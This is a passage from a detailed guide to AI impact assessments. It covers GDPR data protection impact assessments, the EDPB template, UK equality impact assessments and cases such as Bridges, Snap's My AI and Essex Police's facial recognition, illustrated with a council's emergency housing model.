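
- the intended purpose and expected benefit,
- the quality and suitability of the data and the model,
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties,
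- when and how the agency will reassess the system,
- the costs,
- the results of an independent review, and
- the acceptance of the risk by a named official.

The last item, unlike a total of 54 per cent, gives someone a personal reason to read the document. But, as under the UK toolkit, the person who accepts the risk will rarely be among those exposed to it.

The assessment is one of several minimum practices, alongside testing before launch, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. Under the memorandum, agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

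Unlike Canada's Directive, the memorandum does not require agencies to publish the completed assessments. An agency could therefore meet the deadline with seven empty answers, and the public would have no routine way to find out.

### ISO/IEC 42005: a common outline for any organisation

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is guidance on AI impact assessments from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Any organisation that develops or buys an AI system can use it. It covers the assessment process, including when to assess, who is responsible and who approves the result, as well as the contents of the written record.

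That record describes the system and its intended uses, the data, the model, and where and under what conditions people will use it. It then identifies who the system may affect, the benefits and harms the organisation can reasonably foresee, including harms from failure and misuse, and what the organisation will do about them. For the housing model, a useful entry on misuse might be that managers could start using the urgency scores to set caseworkers' targets.

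The standard is voluntary and consists of recommendations, so an organisation cannot pass or fail it. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including a process for assessing impacts on individuals and society. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a process, but not that any particular assessment was done well. Neither standard requires organisations to publish their assessments.

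### US state laws

For private companies in the United States, the duty to assess AI systems comes mostly from state law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious attempt. As passed, it required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care, and focused on discrimination.

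The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, which gave lawmakers another session to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore a poor guide to a company's present duties in Colorado, and a deployer should check the current statute.

California privacy regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require a business covered by the state's privacy law to complete a risk assessment before it starts certain kinds of processing. These include using automated technology to make significant decisions about people. The business has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way. In the assessment, it weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, records its safeguards, and states whether it will go ahead. It must also tell the state's privacy agency that it has done the assessments, but it hands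 over the full documents only on request.

Virginia and several other states require a data protection assessment for some profiling, including profiling with a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment. New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit, which is much narrower. A private landlord in California that used a model to choose tenants could need a risk assessment if it was large enough for the state's privacy law to apply. A city housing department using the same model would not, because California's rules apply to businesses, not public bodies.

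## Data protection impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers what an organisation does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It is narrower than the assessments described so far, but far more organisations have a legal duty to carry one out. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes this duty on companies, charities and public bodies, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

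The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the emergency housing model, that is the council. A software company that runs the model on the council's instructions would be a *processor*, which must help with the DPIA but isn't responsible for it. *Data subjects* are the people the data is about, and *processing* means almost anything an organisation does with data, from collecting it to deleting it.

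Under the EU's 1995 data protection law, organisations had to notify regulators of most processing, and regulators checked the riskier kinds in advance. The GDPR replaced this system with self-assessment in May 2018, as Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA*. Regulators therefore won't see most DPIAs unless they ask for them.

### When a DPIA is compulsory

A controller must complete a DPIA before it starts any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. This test is separate from the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, so a system that isn't on that list can still need a DPIA. The controller doesn't have to establish that the risk is high before the duty applies, because the assessment is meant to determine that.

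Three kinds of processing always require one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of criminal records or of *special category* data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place that is open to the public

The housing model probably falls under the first, because it scores every applicant and their place in the queue can decide whether they have shelter that night. The duty still applies if caseworkers make the final decision, because the rule covers decisions that people base on an automated evaluation as well as fully automated ones. A small council might argue that its scoring isn't "extensive", but it would then have to address the regulators' criteria.

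European regulators published nine of these criteria in 2017:

1. evaluating or scoring people
2. making automated decisions with significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. large-scale processing
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people
8. innovative technology
9. processing that itself stops people from exercising a right or using a service

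Processing that meets two of the criteria usually needs a DPIA, and sometimes meeting one criterion is enough to require it. The housing model meets at least four: it uses new technology, it scores people, those people are vulnerable, and the scores are based partly on their health.

Each national regulator must also publish its own list of processing that requires a DPIA. The list from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) includes innovative technology, with AI as a named example, and the use of profiling or special category data to decide who gets a service, according to *Data protection impact assessments*, a guide from Northern Ireland's official business advice site. Some entries require a DPIA only in combination with another factor, but an AI system that makes predictions about people will nearly always involve another factor, because predicting someone's behaviour or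 needs is a form of evaluation. A model that predicts which roads will need repair may involve no personal data, in which case it needs no DPIA.

The duty can also apply to systems that people don't usually think of as making decisions. EU law requires the largest online platforms to look for systemic risks in their services, such as threats to fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers a DPIA likely to be mandatory if a platform finds any such risk (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026).

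### The four required contents

Article 35 sets a minimum of four contents and leaves the format to the controller.

The DPIA must contain a **systematic description** of the processing and its purposes. For an AI system, this usually means describing at least two activities. Here, the council would train the model on old applications and use it to score new ones. People who applied in 2022 submitted their medical letters to get a room, so the council needs to justify the training separately.

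The controller must then assess **necessity and proportionality**. Processing is necessary only if it achieves its purpose and no less intrusive method would. If most of the delay comes from missing documents and a shorter form would fix it, the model fails this test however accurate it is. Proportionality compares the benefits with the interference with people's rights. Reading applicants' private messages might be the only way to identify a few urgent cases, and therefore necessary, but it would still be disproportionate.

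The third element is the **risks to people's rights and freedoms**. Risks to the council's own budget and reputation don't count here, although they would under the UK Government's risk toolkit. The rights at stake go beyond privacy. According to *Data protection impact assessments*, a DPIA should also consider whether people could suffer significant social or economic disadvantage. For example, it should cover the risk that a family loses its place in the queue because of a wrong score, even if no data is leaked.

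Finally, the DPIA must set out the **safeguards** that will deal with those risks. It doesn't need to show that no risk remains.

The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer, an independent adviser whom all public authorities and some companies must appoint. It must also seek the views of data subjects "where appropriate", and it must review the assessment when the risk changes. Retraining a model on new data or using its scores for a new purpose could easily change the risk.

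### When the regulator must see it first

If the risk is still high after the controller has done what it can to reduce it, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

Suppose a housing application includes the current address of a woman hiding from a violent partner, and the supplier's staff could read it. A leak could get her killed. If the council removes addresses before sending applications to the supplier, this risk falls sharply and the council can probably proceed without consulting the ICO. If the model needs the addresses and no other safeguard is good enough, the council must either drop the plan or send its DPIA to the ICO.

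Under the GDPR, the regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. In the UK, the ICO can tell the controller that the risk is acceptable or that it needs to do more. It can also issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing.

The weakness is that the controller rates its own residual risk. A team in a hurry can avoid a wait of up to fourteen weeks by writing "medium" instead of "high", much as a Canadian department can avoid peer review by scoring its system at the lowest level. The main deterrent in the EU is a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for skipping a required DPIA or consultation. Regulators sometimes check the ratings. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona received a fine under Article 35 even though it had rated 14 of 17 risks as low.

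### Filling in the European template

For years, every national regulator gave its own advice on the format of assessments. France had a software tool, Germany a "standard data protection model" and Spain a risk management guide. In April 2026, the EDPB published a common form, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), with an *Explainer* (2026). Organisations can use any method of analysis and record the results in the template. The template is optional, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

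The last column of this table gives invented entries for the housing model.

| Part of the template | What the team fills in | Housing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overview | Controller, processors, launch date, reasons for the DPIA, its scope, whether to publish it | The council is the controller and the software supplier is the processor. We will publish everything except the security details. |
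| Description | Data, purposes, each stage from collection to deletion, equipment and software | Train on 6,000 past applications, then score new ones. The supplier deletes each new application after scoring it. |
| Legal analysis | Legal basis, why each item of data is needed, how long to keep it, its quality, the planned safeguards | Leave out nationality, which caseworkers do not use to judge urgency. Notes from phone calls are often too short to score reliably. |
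| Necessity and proportionality | Harms that arise even if all goes to plan, alternatives, benefits | A shorter form cut the average wait from nine days to six. The model must beat six. |
| Risk management | What could go wrong, likelihood, severity, extra safeguards, residual risk | A leak could reveal where someone is hiding. Remove addresses before scoring. |
| People involved | The data protection officer's advice and what the team did about it; data subjects' views, or why the team did not get them | The officer advised against using old medical letters. We removed them from the training data. |
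| Decision | Abandon, consult the regulator, approve, or approve with conditions | Approve once the address filter has passed testing. |

The template separates harms that occur when something goes wrong from harms that occur when the system works, which the EDPB describes as risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed". The distinction is valuable for AI because a team with a background in computer security will tend to list hackers, leaks and lost laptops. Such a team could miss the harm to a woman fleeing violence who waits nine days because the model gave her a low score, since there may have been no breach or malfunction.

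The template also addresses a problem with the UK toolkit's scoring, which can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. Teams usually still multiply likelihood by severity, but the EDPB notes that they may treat an extremely severe risk as unacceptable however unlikely it is.

The assessment handles safeguards less well, because a team rates its initial risks as if its planned safeguards were already in place. A safeguard can therefore lower the rating before anyone has implemented it. However, the team must mark each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented, so a reader can see how much the rating depends on unfinished safeguards. The person who approves the project can also make the launch conditional on finishing them.

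The law firm Reed Smith similarly criticises the form for having teams describe most of their safeguards in the legal analysis, two parts before they assess the risks, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A team can avoid this by filling in the risks first, since the GDPR doesn't require it to complete the form in order.

### What happened after the consultation

The public consultation on the template closed on 9 June 2026. Respondents included banking and medical technology associations, a Dutch academic computing organisation and the Japanese company Rakuten.

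CEDPO (2026), a confederation of European data protection officers' associations, welcomed the draft but wanted a short section on AI. The explainer mentions "APIs and models" only in a list of assets, alongside servers and laptops. CEDPO suggested prompting teams to consider how AI affects matters such as accuracy, bias, human oversight and people's ability to understand a result. It also wanted controllers to give reasons whenever they reject their data protection officer's advice, and asked for a list of changes that should trigger a review.

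The industry group Video Games Europe had the opposite concern, that the form could turn DPIAs into technical and contractual catalogues that go beyond what Article 35 requires. More fields also give teams more chances to write empty answers. CEDPO's proposal to separate core questions from those for complex or risky projects would address much of this objection. The AI section would be worth its extra length, because without it a team could complete every field without saying how often the model is wrong. A Catalan form, dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, already has a section on the AI system and combines the DPIA with the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment.

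On 23 October 2026, more than four months after the consultation closed, the EDPB's consultation page still listed the final template as forthcoming. Once it is final, national regulators are due to adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it. Until then, the EDPB encourages organisations to use the draft.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The template could eventually become compulsory. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would keep the duty to carry out DPIAs but replace the national lists of processing that requires a DPIA with a single EU list. The EDPB would also prepare a common template and method, which the Commission would review and adopt in a legally binding act, as the law firm Matheson explains in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

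None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations between them could begin. A team starting a project in the EU now should follow Article 35 as it stands.

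### UK law after the 2025 Act

All the data protection provisions of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force, according to the June 2026 update of the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*. The Act left the DPIA duty essentially unchanged. An earlier bill would have replaced DPIAs with a lighter assessment, but Parliament did not pass it before the 2024 election.

A UK controller therefore still needs a DPIA for processing that is likely to be high risk. The three compulsory cases, the four required elements and the duty to consult the regulator are the same as in the EU. In *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*, the ICO still treats the European guidance as relevant, so the nine criteria remain useful in the UK. The EDPB's template has no official status in the UK, and a team can use the ICO's sample form or design its own.

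The Act did change some of the law that a DPIA has to cover. It gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions about people solely by automated means, with tighter limits where they use special category data. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it, make their case and get a human to intervene. If the council wanted to remove caseworkers from the housing decision, its DPIA would have to show that an applicant with nowhere to sleep could use these rights soon enough to help them.

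Police forces follow similar rules in a separate part of UK law. A poor DPIA can lose them a court case. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found fault with South Wales Police's assessment of live facial recognition.

### Snap's My AI

Britain's best-known dispute over a DPIA for generative AI concerns My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into its messaging app, Snapchat, using OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap released it to paying UK subscribers in February 2023 and to its other UK users that April. Many Snapchat users are between 13 and 17.

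Snap had assessed its My AI chatbot before launch, but in October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the data protection risks of generative AI, particularly to children. If the ICO had made the notice final, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI from UK users until it produced an adequate assessment.

Snap revised the DPIA, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case, satisfied that the new version complied with the law. The revised assessment gave more detail on My AI's processing and on the risks added by generative AI and teenage users. The ICO also said Snap had shown that it had appropriate safeguards in place.

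A company could easily underestimate the difference between a chatbot and its existing services. Snapchat already carried private messages between teenagers, but an assessment that treats My AI as one more chat feature would miss that a 14-year-old may tell a chatbot about an eating disorder she hides from her friends, and that she may not realise a company can keep and use what she types.

The case shows that a regulator will examine the substance of a DPIA and that a company will rewrite one under pressure. But the law requires an adequate DPIA before processing starts, and the ICO accepted Snap's thirteen months after My AI had reached all UK users. The chatbot remained available throughout, and Snap paid no fine. Another company could reasonably conclude that it might avoid a penalty even if it finished its DPIA after launch.

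### Hard case: a model trained on anonymised data

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so a supplier might claim that its model needs no DPIA. Whether this is right depends on the stage of the project.

Collecting personal data and anonymising it are both processing. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), accordingly presents anonymisation as a safeguard that a developer can apply after collecting the data. Training on the resulting anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. But when the council uses the model to score a named applicant, it processes her personal data and needs a DPIA for that use, whatever data the model was trained on.

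Much "anonymised" data also isn't anonymous. If the council deletes names from old applications, a neighbour may still recognise the mother of four who left a particular street in March. Replacing her name with a code doesn't make the data anonymous to anyone who can reverse the code. A model trained on personal data may reproduce some of it. In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB said such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant.

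The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would narrow the definition of personal data, so that data might not count as personal for one organisation even if another could use it to identify someone. White reports that the member states want to keep the current definition.

### Hard case: a purchased model with hidden training data

The council might buy its model from a company that won't disclose the training data. The company may be the controller for the training, but the council is still the controller for its own use of the model. Similarly, Snap built My AI on another company's technology, and the ICO still expected Snap to assess the risks.

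The council can complete much of the DPIA because it knows what data it will send, who will see the scores and what caseworkers will do with them. It can also test the model on old cases that experienced caseworkers have ranked by danger, which would provide evidence for the necessity assessment. A sales brochure is not enough evidence, because the EDPB expects controllers to check that the processing "demonstrably works as intended".

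Testing a model can't show whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB therefore expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to make appropriate checks, such as asking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. How thorough the checks should be depends on the risk to people. A council with one small contract may get no useful reply, but it can ask before signing, when the supplier has more reason to answer.

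If important questions remain unanswered, the council should record them as risks. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, a department that doesn't know an answer picks the lowest score. The council could approve the model on condition that the supplier answers the questions, or buy from someone else. If the unknowns leave a high residual risk and the council still wants to go ahead, it must consult the ICO.

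### Hard case: harm to a group

If people on one housing estate usually apply by phone and the model gives phone applications lower scores, the whole estate waits longer. Every applicant is a data subject, so this harm falls within the DPIA. The team could still miss it by considering one applicant at a time, because a two-day delay looks minor until someone compares the estate with the rest of the borough.

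Now suppose the council adds up the scores by neighbourhood, sees little urgent need on that estate and closes the advice centre there. The totals don't identify anyone. Some of the people who lose the centre have never applied for housing support, so the council's model has never processed any data about them.

A DPIA deals poorly with this harm. In the proportionality part of the template, teams discuss benefits "for the data subject and collectively" but compare them only with the effects on data subjects. The council could therefore count faster decisions across the borough as a benefit and ignore residents who lost their advice centre. Article 35 begins with risks to "natural persons", a wider group than data subjects, so a team has good grounds for including those residents. But a regulator would find it hard to fault a DPIA that left them out.

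## Equality impact assessment

A public body uses an equality impact assessment (EIA) to work out whether a policy or system would affect some groups of people, such as disabled people or Black people, differently from others, and what to do about it. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can easily miss these groups. In England, courts enforce the statutory duty behind the EIA, but no law requires anyone to write one.

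### The three aims and "due regard"

The public sector equality duty (PSED) is in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Scotland and Wales. In everything it does, a public authority must have due regard to the need to

- eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and anything else the Act prohibits,
- advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't, and
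- foster good relations between them.

All three aims cover eight characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The first aim also covers marriage and civil partnership. The duty also applies to a private company while it carries out a public function, such as running a prison. It would not normally apply to a company that only sells software to a council.

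*Due regard* means properly considering the three aims and then deciding how much weight to give them, according to the UK Government's guidance, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023). The courts have made this more precise. In *Brown*, a 2008 case about post office closures, the High Court set out principles for an earlier duty on disability, and judges now apply them to section 149:

- The people taking the decision must know about the duty.
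- They must consider it before and at the time of the decision, not afterwards.
- They must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind.
- They cannot delegate it.
- The duty continues after the decision.
- They should keep a record, although this is only good practice.

Courts later added that a body without the information it needs must get it, which often means consulting the groups concerned. If the body has considered the effects rigorously, it can decide how much weight to give them. A council can therefore lawfully adopt a housing model that makes things worse for some older applicants, as long as this isn't unlawful discrimination and the council understood the effect when it decided.

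### Where the law requires an assessment

The legal status of an EIA depends on where in the UK the public body is.

| Place | Law | Must the body assess impacts? | Must it publish the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England | Section 149 | It must have due regard, in any form it likes | No |
| Scotland | Section 149 and regulations of 2012 | Yes, for new or revised policies, as far as the duty makes it necessary | Yes, if it adopts the policy |
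| Wales | Section 149 and regulations of 2011 | Yes, for proposed policies and those under review | Yes, if the impact is substantial |
| Northern Ireland | Section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 | Yes, under an equality scheme that the body must draw up | Yes |

Northern Ireland's equality law is separate from the Equality Act. Its list of protected characteristics includes political opinion and whether someone has dependants, neither of which is on the British list. A body there that publishes an assessment must also show that it considered alternative policies.

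Leslie and colleagues therefore overstate what English law requires when they call EIAs obligatory in the Alan Turing Institute's workbook. Writing one is still sensible, because if someone challenges a decision in court, the public body has to show that it had due regard, and a record made at the time is the easiest evidence.

English public bodies must publish equality objectives and some information about compliance, but not individual EIAs. In *Public Sector Equality Duty*, the government suggests that expecting publication could have a "chilling effect" on what officials write. But people can't easily challenge an assessment they haven't seen, and they must normally apply within three months if they want a court to review a decision.

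### What to do for an AI system

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the regulator for the duty. Its *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) is for anyone in a public body who buys, commissions, builds, adapts, uses or oversees AI, or trains the staff who use it. The council would have the same duty whether it bought its emergency housing model or built it. The government's guidance sets out the general steps, and the EHRC describes some additional risks specific to AI.

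The council would start with evidence about who applies for emergency housing and what happens to them. Under *Public Sector Equality Duty*, "We do not have the evidence" is not an acceptable answer, though the effort to gather it can be proportionate to the stakes. The guidance describes a council that wanted to close a library and compared the ethnicity of that library's users with that of other library users and local people. It found a difference in the share of Asian users but closed the library anyway, and the court rejected a complaint that it should have investigated further.

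The team then assesses the *effects on each group*, good and bad, including their size and how many people they reach. These effects may have little to do with the model's accuracy. For example, even a perfect ranking won't help deaf applicants who can't take the phone call that follows a high score.

English equality law requires less consideration of alternatives than data protection law does. The council should look for ways to prevent or offset a harm, such as texting deaf applicants, but the government tells public bodies not to assess options they aren't considering. A team could therefore complete its EIA without asking whether a shorter form would be fairer than using any model.

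The EIA record must reach the people making the decision. If the council's cabinet is deciding whether to approve the housing model, its members must see an accurate summary of the equality evidence and the planned safeguards. A line in the papers saying that officers have completed an EIA is not enough for members to understand what they are deciding.

*Monitoring* matters particularly for AI because a system can change the data it later learns from. The EHRC gives the example of a police force that arrests young people and Black people more often than others and releases most of them without charge. It keeps their pictures, trains its facial recognition system on them and uses the system to decide where to send officers. When the force realises the system may be reinforcing its own bias, it suspends the system and looks for better data.

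Staff may not understand how the AI product they are buying makes decisions, so the council should settle what information and test results it needs before it signs the contract.

The duty also applies to routine decisions about individuals. In one of the government's examples, a homeless man and his doctor told a council that he had a mental health condition. The council should have asked for more information, because the condition could have affected his application, but it did not. A housing model would score whatever was on the form, so a caseworker would still have to notice when an answer needed following up.

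If a public body fails in its duty, the EHRC can require it to comply within 28 days and can go to court if it does not. The EHRC or anyone affected can also seek judicial review, in which a judge can cancel the decision or declare that the body broke the law.

### The Bridges case

The leading judgment on AI and the duty is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). From May 2017, the force trialled live facial recognition at public events. Cameras on vans and poles filmed everyone who passed. Software from NEC converted each face into measurements and compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person. The system immediately deleted the measurements of everyone else. Over about 50 deployments, it may have scanned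 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people the police had no interest in.

On 21 December 2017, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was on a Cardiff shopping street, a few feet from one of the vans. He said he had seen no warning before he got that close. The watchlists that day contained 919 entries, including every person suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges said the cameras filmed him again the following March outside a defence exhibition. He asked the High Court to rule the trial unlawful, with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

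The first concerned privacy. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its interference with people's private lives was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

The second was the DPIA, which described the system, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive and stated that the force intended to scan as many people as possible. It concluded that the trial would comply with Article 8. Since the trial did not comply, the judges held that the DPIA had failed to assess the risks properly or to address them. Even a careful DPIA can therefore fail because of a mistake about the law. The judges did not decide whether the DPIA should have covered racial and gender bias, because that was outside the ground of appeal.

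The third ground was the equality duty. The force had written an EIA in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and never followed it up. Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether NEC's software was biased, despite scientific evidence that some facial recognition software makes more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. He did not claim that NEC's software was biased. The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in his complaint, since nobody had produced firm evidence of bias in this particular software. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was the wrong way round, because the duty is meant to make a public body look for what it might otherwise overlook.

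The judges rejected four answers to Bridges's complaint:

- **An officer checked every match.** People also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and a check on individual matches doesn't tell the force whether its software is biased.
- **A police constable had reviewed the alerts and seen no bias.** Of 208 false alerts, 98.5 per cent were for people he classed as "white north European". But the force had deleted the data on everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. About three false alerts were for other people. Three would be a lot if only a few hundred of them had walked past, and very few if there had been tens of thousands.
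- **The supplier had vouched for its product.** An NEC manager stated that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details. The force obtained his statement only after Bridges sued.
- **It was only a trial.** The duty is the same during a trial, and the judges suggested that getting the relevant information may matter even more at that stage.

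The force were in breach because they had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. They would still have been in breach if later tests had shown the software to be perfectly fair. A force that tested its software thoroughly might comply even if it found a disparity.

Both sides agreed that a declaration was a sufficient remedy, so the court did not order the force to stop. The judgment still gave every other force a reason to get its software tested, and in 2022 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested NEC's algorithm.

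### Facial recognition after Bridges

The next major case hardly concerned the equality duty. Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, was near London Bridge in February 2024 when the Metropolitan Police's system matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy, and the EHRC intervened.

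Thompson and Carlo lost their High Court challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in April 2026 (*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026). The court found that the policy now set clear enough limits on where, why and against whom officers could use the cameras. Thompson and Carlo raised concerns about ethnic minority areas but brought no claim under the public sector equality duty (PSED), so the ruling doesn't establish that the force complied with it. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity and reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

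Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Big Brother Watch obtained the force's EIA through a freedom of information request and shared it with the trade publication Computer Weekly. *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported in May 2025 that the EIA relied on the NPL's tests of NEC's software to justify its threshold for a match, although Essex did not use that software. The force had also repeated Corsight's claim to have the lowest bias of any algorithm tested by a US standards agency, which the agency's published data did not support. In January 2025, five months after launch, the force had done no "formal or detailed" testing of its own. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, called the document "clearly inadequate". The force replied that its supplier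 had a contractual duty to ensure sufficient testing, but a public body cannot delegate its equality duty.

By then the force had commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past its cameras. The force's latest *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports that if 100 Black people and 100 white people on a watchlist passed the cameras, the system would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people. The force paused deployments in August 2025, after three wrong alerts in nine days, and Jennings also links a pause to the Cambridge findings. Corsight altered the algorithm. In a separate test of Corsight's software in May 2025, the NPL found a statistically significant difference between groups at lower thresholds, but not at the one Essex uses. The force kept its threshold and now plans to review alerts by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter.

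This EIA is far better than the one Yeung criticised because it contains tests of the right software, but it still has gaps. Jennings writes that the Cambridge test found no disparity in incorrect identifications. But Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If mistakes were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4 per cent of the time. Jennings may have been describing only the results at the force's own threshold, but the EIA does not mention that four of the six were Black.

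The EIA also treats race almost entirely as a question of accuracy. Yeung had pointed out that the earlier version ignored how many people from some minorities are in police databases, and therefore on watchlists. A system that was equally accurate for every race would still stop more people from a group that the police had arrested more often. Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026) reports that the ICO, which revealed the Essex pause, wants every force to test routinely for discrimination arising from "watchlist composition" as well as from the technology.

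In November 2026, the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for users of facial recognition and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Until Parliament passes the law, the equality duty remains one of the main legal reasons for a police force to test its software for bias.

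### When a supplier won't disclose its training data

*Bridges* settles part of this problem. The Court of Appeal accepted that commercial secrecy may be "understandable", but said it does not excuse the public body. But the court did not hold that a public body must see the training data. Bridges's expert witness thought nobody could rule out bias without knowing what was in the data. NEC disagreed, and the judges declined to settle the point. Their reference to independent verification suggests that a good test of the system's outputs could be enough.

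For the housing model, a good test would use the version the council is buying, on applicants like its own, for the same task. Essex's first EIA failed on all three counts. One of its tests used another company's software, and the US agency's figures were for checking one face against one picture, as at a passport gate, rather than against a whole watchlist. The contract could give the council a right to test the model. If a supplier refuses both to disclose its data and to allow testing, the council has no good way to show due regard and should buy something else.

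### When nobody has recorded ethnicity

Suppose 40 per cent of applicants for emergency housing left the ethnicity question blank. The council can't assume that these applicants resemble those who answered, because people who distrust the council may be more likely to leave it blank. The council has a duty to fill important gaps where it reasonably can. It could ask a sample of past applicants, talk to local community groups, or test the model on pairs of applications with the same facts, one in fluent English and one not.

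South Wales Police had a good reason for lacking the data, because deleting the faces of passers-by protected their privacy. The Cambridge researchers avoided the problem by recruiting actors whose ethnicity they knew. A council can do something similar with a few hundred volunteers or invented applications, without holding ethnicity data on everyone who needs a bed. UK data protection law also allows organisations to process such data for equality monitoring, subject to conditions, so privacy seldom fully justifies not knowing how a system affects different ethnic groups.

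### When the disadvantage is only about income

If the model gives lower scores to people who apply by phone because they can't afford internet access, the equality duty may not help them. Class, caring responsibilities and single parenthood are not protected characteristics. In *Public Sector Equality Duty*, the government tells public bodies that considering such traits won't help them comply unless there is a clear correlation with a protected characteristic. There is often such a correlation. For example, most single parents are women. If phone applicants are more often old or disabled, the council must consider the effect on those groups. A poor, healthy man of 30 with no internet access would benefit only if the council fixed the problem for those groups.

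Section 1 of the Equality Act contains a separate duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage in strategic decisions. Scotland brought it into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021. It was not in force in England, but the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to activate it. An English team can include income in its assessment voluntarily. The template that Essex Police used has a box for socio-economic background, where Jennings wrote, without giving evidence, that the force expected no differential impact.

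### When people belong to two protected groups

A system can look fair to women and fair to Black people while being unfair to Black women. The supplier's test results in the Essex EIA show how this can happen. The table gives false matches per 10,000 comparisons. The averages assume that each group had the same number of comparisons.

| | White | Black | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
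| Women | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 9 | |

Women as a whole do slightly better than men, and the gap between Black and white people is small. But Black women have the highest rate, more than twice that of white women. Jennings follows the supplier in reporting this gap as a difference of 6 in 10,000, which makes it sound negligible.

Section 149 refers to people who share "a" protected characteristic, and a team that fills in one box per characteristic can miss effects on people with a particular combination, such as Black women. The Act has a provision on discrimination because of two characteristics together, but governments left it out of force for more than a decade. A public body must still consider effects rigorously, so it has good reason to check combinations when it has the figures. The police template includes a reminder to do so, but the sections on sex and ethnicity in the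 Essex EIA don't mention Black women's higher rate of false matches.

Samples shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Among 6,000 past housing applications, there might be 30 from disabled Bangladeshi women, too few to distinguish a small bias from chance. The council could ask those women, or an organisation that works with them, what went wrong when they applied.

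## Human rights impact assessment and the Council of Europe's method

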